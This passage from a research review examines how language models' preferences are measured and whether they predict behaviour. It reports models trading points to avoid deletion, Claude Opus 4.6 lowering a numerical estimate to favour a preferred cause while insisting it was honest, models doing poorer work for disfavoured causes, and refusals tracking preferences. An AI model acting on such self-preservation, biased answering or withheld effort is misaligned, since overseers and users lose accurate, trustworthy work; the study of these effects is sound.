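That conclusion is too strong, because a model may make no trade-off when it has a very strong preference. Claude Opus 4.1 did not change its choices as the threatened loss of computing power grew. An agent that cared more about points than about any loss on offer would always take the points, and so would show the same pattern. Its choices would be consistent, but the experiment would not have measured where it would switch. The researchers could look for the switch by offering a smaller gain for choosing 3, such as a tenth of a point.

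The label "weak" is misleading too. To count as a smooth trade-off or a threshold, a model's choices had to move in the same direction at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 trials at each intensity, chance can easily reverse the direction at one step. When GPT-4o faced deletion, the share of trials in which it chose its usual option changed by 100 percentage points between the lowest and highest values, yet the result counted as weak because the share didn't move in the same direction at every step. The fitted curve is a better guide to such cases because it uses all the trials together.

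Under the threat of deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed clear and very different dispositions, at least with this wording. The intensity of the threat stood for the chance of deletion. Opus 4.1 chose 3 at intensity 0 and gave it up from intensity 1. Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing 3 up to intensity 4 and gave it up from 5, where deletion was as likely as not.

Other results suggest that a model was responding to the mere mention of an outcome. The fitted curve for GPT-4o implies that it chose 3 only about 10 per cent of the time, and so usually gave up a point, even when the free time on offer was 0, which the prompt defined as none. A researcher who had started at intensity 1 would probably have concluded that GPT-4o valued even a little free time more than a point.

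Mikaelson and colleagues also considered that a model might avoid shutdown only because it could not earn points in later rounds. They told the model that this was the final round, and report that the changes in behaviour did not fit a purely strategic explanation. A further test would be to vary the number of points at stake. If a model gives up one point to avoid a 50 per cent chance of deletion, it should need a higher chance before it gives up ten. If it switched at 50 per cent regardless of the points, that would suggest it was following a rule, such as avoiding any risk of 50 per cent or more, rather than weighing points against deletion.

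### Leaving the conversation

Leaving a conversation can also show that a model would rather not continue it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) calls this bailing and describes three ways models were able to do it. A model could call a tool that ended the conversation, write a particular phrase, or say so when a message that the researchers inserted after its reply asked whether it wanted to leave.

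Researchers took two large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots and had three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, respond to every user message. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the form of exit. These rates are partly a result of the method, because the earlier replies in the conversations came from other chatbots, and a separate test showed that a model can be up to four times as likely to leave after another model's reply. The researchers also estimate that 22 per cent of the exits in response to a direct question about leaving were false positives. After adjusting for both, they estimate the real range at 0.06 to 7 per cent.

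Part of the remaining variation comes from what each form of exit requires. A model has to use a tool or a phrase without being prompted, and may forget about it in a long conversation. The direct question reminds the model each time that it can leave. It also introduces position bias, so the researchers ran it with "continue" first and with "leave" first. The same preference could therefore produce a low leaving rate with the tool and a high one with the question. Leaving rates for two kinds of conversation are comparable only when the form of exit is the same.

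The rate also depends on the length of the conversation, because Ensign and colleagues counted a conversation once if the model chose to leave at any point. They did this so that a single long conversation that the model always wanted to leave would not dominate the count. A model with a 1 per cent chance of leaving after each user message would leave about 5 per cent of conversations with five user messages and 18 per cent of those with twenty. To compare topics fairly, a researcher would also have to allow for how long people talk about each one.

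To compare situations directly, they wrote 1,630 single messages in 163 categories, based partly on the real conversations that Qwen had left. They gave each message to many different models, ten times for each form of exit. The median leaving rate was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic models and 3.9 per cent for open models. Models left in some predictable situations, such as abuse and harmful requests. Less predictably, Qwen sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out a mistake, and some models left when a user insisted on being the assistant.

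Most of the evidence suggests that leaving is not just another form of refusal, so it could add to what researchers already know from refusals. In up to 13 per cent of the real conversations, models left without refusing the request, although for the tool and the phrase this is an estimate from separate runs. Across models, the refusal rate did not appear to predict the leaving rate. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. With a jailbreak, these models left without refusing in up to 34 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 2 per cent without one.

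A jailbreak may stop a model from writing a refusal without removing whatever made it avoid the request, so the model leaves instead. The model may also leave because the jailbreak itself is unusual and often unpleasant text. Adding the same jailbreak to harmless requests would help separate the two explanations.

A researcher also learns little about what a model would rather do if its only alternative to the conversation is to leave. She could learn more by letting it choose among continuing, moving to a different conversation, and ending the session. If the model usually moved, it would seem to object to the particular conversation. If it usually ended the session, it might be treating its work as finished.

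Instructions can affect the leaving rate as much as the form of the exit does. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, but told it to use the tool only as a last resort, after trying many times to redirect the user and giving an explicit warning. The model was also told never to use the tool when someone might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. If Opus 4 rarely leaves, the reason may be these rules rather than contentment.

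## Checks against known preferences and other behaviour

A researcher who infers from 900 choices that a language model dislikes tedious work usually has no independent record of the model's preferences to compare with her result, but she can check her method in two ways. She can give a system a known preference and see whether the method recovers it from the system's choices. She can also measure a preference in one task and see whether it predicts what the system does in a different task.

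A method can recover preferences accurately and still measure something that affects only the answers to the researcher's questions. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the inferred preferences predict the system's other behaviour.

### What the CoinRun agents pursued

Experiments with the video game CoinRun showed that training a system towards a goal does not guarantee that it acquires that goal. In the game, a character runs through a level and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at getting there, but an observer could not tell from this whether they wanted the coin or only to reach the end of the level, because either goal would have led to the same behaviour.

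When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The researchers counted these cases separately from those in which an agent died or got stuck, because an agent that died on the way may have wanted the coin but lacked the skill to reach it.

Even after the coin has moved, a simple count of coins can overstate an agent's interest in them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and ran on past it, so its small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. A count therefore needs a comparison with what an agent would collect in passing, just as the letter counts in the room experiment needed a comparison with an even spread.

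Adding a little variety to training was enough to change the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. The same precaution applies to language models. If a developer trains a model to favour creative tasks, and all the creative tasks in training are short, the model may have learned to favour short tasks instead. To find out which it prefers, the developer has to test long creative tasks against short repetitive ones.

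### Recovering weights from choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a large set of random preferences. They set up 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score, where

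score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, scaled to be comparable across attributes, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60, floor area a weight of −30, and everything else 0. A condo with 0.8 for height and 0.5 for area scores 48 − 15 = 33. A condo with 0.4 for height and 0.1 for area scores 24 − 3 = 21. Macbeth picks the first condo, even though it has more of the floor area he dislikes.

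The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. Common sense could not supply them either, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character, each in a fresh conversation, and fitted a logistic regression. In its simplest form, for options A and B, this is

log odds of choosing A = v₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + v₅(a₅ − b₅)

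Here a and b are the two options' values on each attribute, and the fitted v's estimate the weights the model used. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the models to imagine making such a decision and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the researchers set and weights recovered from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
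| Weights the model reported and weights recovered from its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the original model reported and weights recovered from the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The regression recovered the set weights well from the choices. Based on the correlations, the set weights account for about 71 and 76 per cent of the variation in the recovered weights. The rest could arise because training did not instil the weights exactly or because the regression used only 50 choices per character. As with the proposed matching experiment, running the same analysis on a program with exactly the set weights would show how much of the error comes from the method.

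As in Buchanan and Foster's test with risk aversion, the researchers analysed the choices with the same formula that had generated the training data. A model that first ruled out every condo with low ceilings and then compared the rest would not fit the formula, but the regression would still return five weights. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models made them on behalf of characters. The result is good evidence that regression can recover weights from a model's choices, but it provides little evidence about preferences the models hold as assistants.

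The reports were less accurate than the choices but still informative. They can't have been guesses based on what people usually like, because the original models' reports had almost no correlation with the weights in use. Training on correct reports for half the characters improved the reports about the other half. It also improved reports about characters that had never appeared in the preference training, where the models relied on their own assumptions about what someone would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

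These correlations for reports and choices aren't quite comparable. Plunkett and colleagues compared the choices with the weights they had set, but compared the reports with the weights recovered from the choices, so any error in the regression also counts against the reports. The correlations also don't establish whether the models introspect, since training may have taught them to report the weights as well as to use them. And models that report accurately on Macbeth's choice of condos may not be as accurate on subjects such as their own wellbeing, where training may have shaped the answers.

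### Recovering the priorities of a persona

A researcher can also set a preference without training the model, by describing the preference in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues' personas showed how far a prompt can rearrange a model's ranking of tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* gave 24 such personas to three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The personas differed in how much they cared about their own money, another player's money, the gap between the two, and the environment.

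Each model then played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In one game, they could contribute tokens to a common good, which cost the contributor money but raised the players' combined earnings when returns were equal. In another, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contribution was too small. In the third, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The players' choices also had a stated effect on the environment, and the researchers reported this effect separately from the money.

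The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome, apart from a constant that sets the unit, at

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the environmental outcome. θ_m is the weight on money in general, and θ_a, the altruism share, is the part of that weight that goes to the partner. θ_eq is positive if the model dislikes a gap between the players and negative if it likes one. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the weights, because choices alone cannot separate that scale from noise.

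A model that contributes little may be selfish, but it may also be failing to look ahead, repeating its last choice or picking at random. The researchers therefore estimated these tendencies together with the preferences. Leaving out the part that deals with planning, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βq_a + br_a) / Σ exp(βq_k + br_k) + ε / 11

where the sum runs over all 11 actions k. The value of the action is q_a, and β sets how closely choices follow value. The term r_a is 1 if the action repeats the previous choice and 0 otherwise, so b measures perseveration, as the weights on past choices did in Lau and Glimcher's regression. With probability ε the model picks any of the 11 actions at random. Two further numbers describe how much the model discounts later rounds and how often it considers only the current one.

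One game played once could not separate all of these. The researchers used 500 scenarios per game, with different stakes, partners and lengths, and ran 100 of them ten times each. The repeated runs measure how much a model's choices vary when the scenario stays the same. Comparing different scenarios shows what the model will give up to get something else. The models also took 15 one-shot choice tests adapted from behavioural economics.

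The recovered weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and at 0.83 in the one-shot tests. The table gives some of the averages underlying these correlations.

| Intended weight | Recovered from games | Recovered from one-shot tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
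| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The games recovered extreme priorities well and moderate ones poorly. Intended money weights of a third and a half produced almost the same average recovered weight, although each average mixes personas that also differed in other ways. Despite this, the four recovered money weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the intended ones, because the values at 0 and 1 dominate the calculation. The method can show whether a model is mainly selfish, but its estimate of how much money the model would give up for the environment is less reliable.

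A persona told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.88 in the contribution game, but 0.42 in the game with the shared stock. In that game, the models may have followed the instruction less closely, misjudged how to protect the stock, or faced choices that revealed little about the weight. If the analysis also recovered about 0.42 for a program with exactly the intended weights, the low figure would be due to the game rather than the models.

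Estimation error does not account for all of the mismatch. The researchers predicted choices in scenarios they had not used for fitting, once with the preferences fixed at the intended values and once with them free to differ. The free version predicted better, even though the fixed version could still adjust its account of the model's errors. The models' choices therefore apparently followed somewhat different priorities from those the researchers had told them to hold. Alternatively, the formula for U may leave out something the models respond to, which the freed weights then partly absorb. The researchers acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together is not guaranteed to separate them uniquely, and they tested only one wording of each persona and each game.

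### From simple choices to games

The same models also played without a persona. In the one-shot tests, all three gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own, but in every game their altruism was close to zero. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests.

Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used the preferences from the one-shot tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than predicted.

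Preferences inferred from one game did better at predicting behaviour in another. When the model was given a persona, its fitted values and error tendencies usually predicted its most likely action in a new game at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions optimally. The model's behaviour in games therefore seems to have a stable component that the one-shot tests don't detect.

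The models may treat a game as something to win, or they may care less about a partner who follows a fixed rule than about a person who passively receives money. To test the first explanation, a researcher could describe the same decision, with the same payoffs and recipient, once as a round in a game and once as a division of money. If the model were generous under only one description, that would show that the description matters. She could then test the second explanation by keeping the description and payoffs fixed and varying the recipient.

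### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested whether models' preferences between donation recipients predict their other behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used 72 recipients and five models from two developers, which they do not name. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and also had it rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings from the pairwise choices agreed closely with the direct rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

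The models then advised a user on which of two recipients to give money to. Their advice closely followed their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the models could not have been trying to agree with an earlier answer.

This is strong evidence of a stable disposition but a fairly easy test of prediction. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both by judging which organisation does more good. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which the researchers note may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

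Refusals are a better test of prediction, because refusing is a different act from ranking. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When a model ranked both recipients low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently, saying that the choice was a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals for the least preferred quarter of recipients and 96 to 99 per cent for the most preferred quarter.

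Controversy could explain part of this pattern. If training made a model cautious about controversial organisations, it would rank them low and be less likely to recommend them. Comparing recipients that people consider equally controversial would show whether the ranking still predicts refusals.

The researchers also tested whether the models answered questions more accurately when a recipient they preferred would benefit. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from a reading test called BoolQ, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, but the differences in accuracy were under one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, which was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of questions, and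 two showed no reliable relationship.

A correlation of 0.64 is compatible with an effect this small because the correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference across recipients, while the percentage points measure how much it rises. One of the two sets contained 9,427 questions, so the test could detect differences that no user would notice.

It is also unclear whether the promised donation caused the differences. An organisation's name may distract a model or make it more cautious, in ways that happen to match its ranking. The opposite result for one model makes this more plausible. To test this, a researcher could mention the same names without promising anything, for example by saying that a volunteer at the organisation had typed out the passage. If accuracy varied just as much, the promise would not be the cause.

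Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on longer tasks, in which the models used tools to find information or solve computer-security problems. This doesn't conflict with the reading test, because an effect as small as the one found there would be very hard to detect on these longer tasks. If a model succeeds at half of them, a researcher would need about 39,000 runs for preferred recipients and as many for the others to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. The result therefore makes large effects unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones.

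### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman looked for effects on effort in tasks where quality can vary more. Seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcomes included lives saved in a particular country and specific government policies.

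Each language model had chosen between many pairs of these outcomes, and a predictive model fitted to those choices correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting. For every comparison, the researchers promised the language model an outcome from the top third of its ranking in one prompt and one from the bottom third in another. Three other language models then judged which piece was better without knowing what the prompts had promised. The table shows how often the judges picked the piece written after the top-third promise, excluding ties.

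| Comparison | Wins for the first, per cent | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Exhortation to do well against none | 76.8 | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5 | 35.7 to 45.3 |

A preferred outcome therefore had little or no effect. Even at the top of its range, the effect would be only about an eighth as large as the exhortation's in log odds. Outcomes further apart in a model's ranking didn't produce a clearer difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

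The exhortation had easily beaten the plain prompt, so the models had room to improve. Offering them outcomes they had ranked highly did not improve their writing. Zhou and Ackerman found that judges preferred the pieces written for those outcomes to the plain-prompt pieces only 48.6 per cent of the time.

The models may not have believed that an essay competition would save a thousand lives. In the discussion of *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, one reader similarly said it is hard to put lives at stake in an essay task and keep it realistic. The reply was that a more elaborate scenario can cue a model about what the researcher wants to see. Asking the model in a separate conversation how likely the sponsor is to pay would give some idea of its beliefs without changing the task.

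The models may also follow a norm of doing the work they are asked to do, whoever benefits. A professional translator who cares more about giraffes than pandas would not normally let that preference make her translations for a panda charity worse.

The models wrote worse pieces when success would fund a harmful cause, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate the models. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the poorer work may be a mild form of refusal. Still, the result shows that a task's consequences can affect how well a model does it.

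Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks. But a model could do harm on behalf of a cause without working harder for it. For example, the models that recommended their preferred recipients to donors only had to give advice.

### When values affect the answer itself

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found effects in situations where a model's answer directly settles an outcome and nobody can easily check it. In one test, they first asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to choose one at random. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. The bias remained even when the models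 had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

This is a better test of prediction than the donation advice. The user had asked for a random choice, so a model following the request did not need to use its preferences. A habit of naming familiar activities could still influence both answers. Controlling for how often each activity appears in ordinary text would help rule this out.

In another test, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was good. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to stay below 40 million to help the good cause. In its summarized reasoning, it lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that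 it was being honest.

A preference can affect the answer to the giraffe question much more easily than it can affect answers on a reading test. Several assumptions about the number of spots per giraffe are defensible, so a model can change the result without making an obvious mistake. A single number also determines where the money goes, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition.

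An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to testing effort. Models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the results on writing, but completing the transfer directly produces the preferred outcome, so the model may persist for that reason and not because it treats the outcome as a reward for good work. Rewarding a neutral task with the same transfer would show whether this difference matters.

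Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the effect sizes are not a sound basis for ranking developers. They also inferred some of the values from the same behaviour those values were supposed to explain. This is enough to show a bias, but they can claim to have predicted behaviour from a preference only where they measured the preference separately, as they did with the leisure activities.

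### Stated values and actions

A model's general values often predict its particular actions poorly. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose in a range of cultural and social scenarios. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the highest rate was 0.653, for GPT-4o mini. Both models are old, but *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only a modest correspondence between ten newer models' answers to a values questionnaire and their choices in scenarios.

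The same study found only a modest correspondence in people too. A person can value tradition and still skip a family dinner, because honesty, tiredness and the weather also affect what she does. A weak link between a broad value and one action is therefore poor evidence that the value is fake. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that much of the evidence for a gap in language models comes from broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in humans. They compare these traits with questions about whether someone intends to do a specific thing, which predict human behaviour much better.

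A closer match between question and behaviour also helps to explain some of the successes. Slama and colleagues asked about particular recipients and then observed advice about those same recipients, and the Claude models in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment often went to a room full of the topics they had named. But a close match is not always enough. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the costs of specific medical errors and still found that costs fitted to the models' decisions described those decisions better than the stated costs did.

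### Four readings of a failed prediction

When an inferred preference fails to predict a model's other behaviour, the model may have no real preference, or only a weak one. It may also have a preference that operates only in some contexts, or the task may give it no opportunity to act on the preference. Each of these explanations predicts a different result in a further test.

| Reading | Result that would support it |
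|---|---|
| No real preference | The ranking changes with the wording, or predicts no choice that has consequences |
| Weak preference | An effect appears and grows as the stakes rise |
| Preference tied to a context | The ranking predicts behaviour in some situations, and changing one feature of the others restores the effect |
| No room in the task | A direct instruction to do better or worse changes nothing either |

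A model can rank options consistently without preferring any of them. As a control, Slama and colleagues asked their models to put the recipients in alphabetical order, and the models did so almost perfectly. That ranking was very consistent, but it did not show that the models preferred organisations beginning with A. A ranking becomes evidence of a preference when it also predicts what the model does without being told to use it.

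For the writing tasks, the exhortation makes lack of room an unlikely explanation. A weak preference is harder to rule out. Larger gaps in the ranking had no visible effect, but even the largest gap would have meant little to the models if they doubted that any sponsor would pay. Given the donation advice and the biased picks, the models' rankings most plausibly guide their judgements about which option to favour and have much less influence on how well they write. However, this comparison is indirect because different groups obtained the results with different models and outcomes.

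A single experiment could compare a model's stated preferences with both its choices and its effort. A researcher would take pairs of charities that the model ranks far apart and give it a real ten dollars to divide between them. In other conversations, the same model would write essays, with ten dollars going to one of the charities if the essay was good. If the model gave more money to the charity it ranked higher but wrote equally good essays for both, the preference would be real but would not extend to effort. If it divided the money evenly or at random, its ranking would probably be no more than an answer to a hypothetical question. Some of the essay prompts would also urge the model to try harder, to check that it could have written better essays.

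The reading test needs a different check of whether the model has room to vary its performance. A model that knows the one right answer to a question can't do better, but it can do worse. A researcher could tell the model to get a tenth of the questions wrong and see whether its accuracy falls by about that much. If it does, the model could have withheld effort from a recipient it disliked, and the tiny differences that Slama and colleagues found would mean that it mostly didn't.

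These experiments used preferences between outcomes in the world, such as which charity receives money. They don't show whether a model does worse work on tasks it would rather avoid. One way to test this is to ask the model for its best work, which should help most on tasks where it has been making less effort. If the request improved a tedious task, such as writing alphabetical lists, much more than a creative one, such as writing metaphors, and both had the same room for improvement, that would be evidence that the model's preference between the tasks had affected its effort. Comparing the quality of its work on the two tasks wouldn't be enough, because a model may prefer the tasks it is good at.
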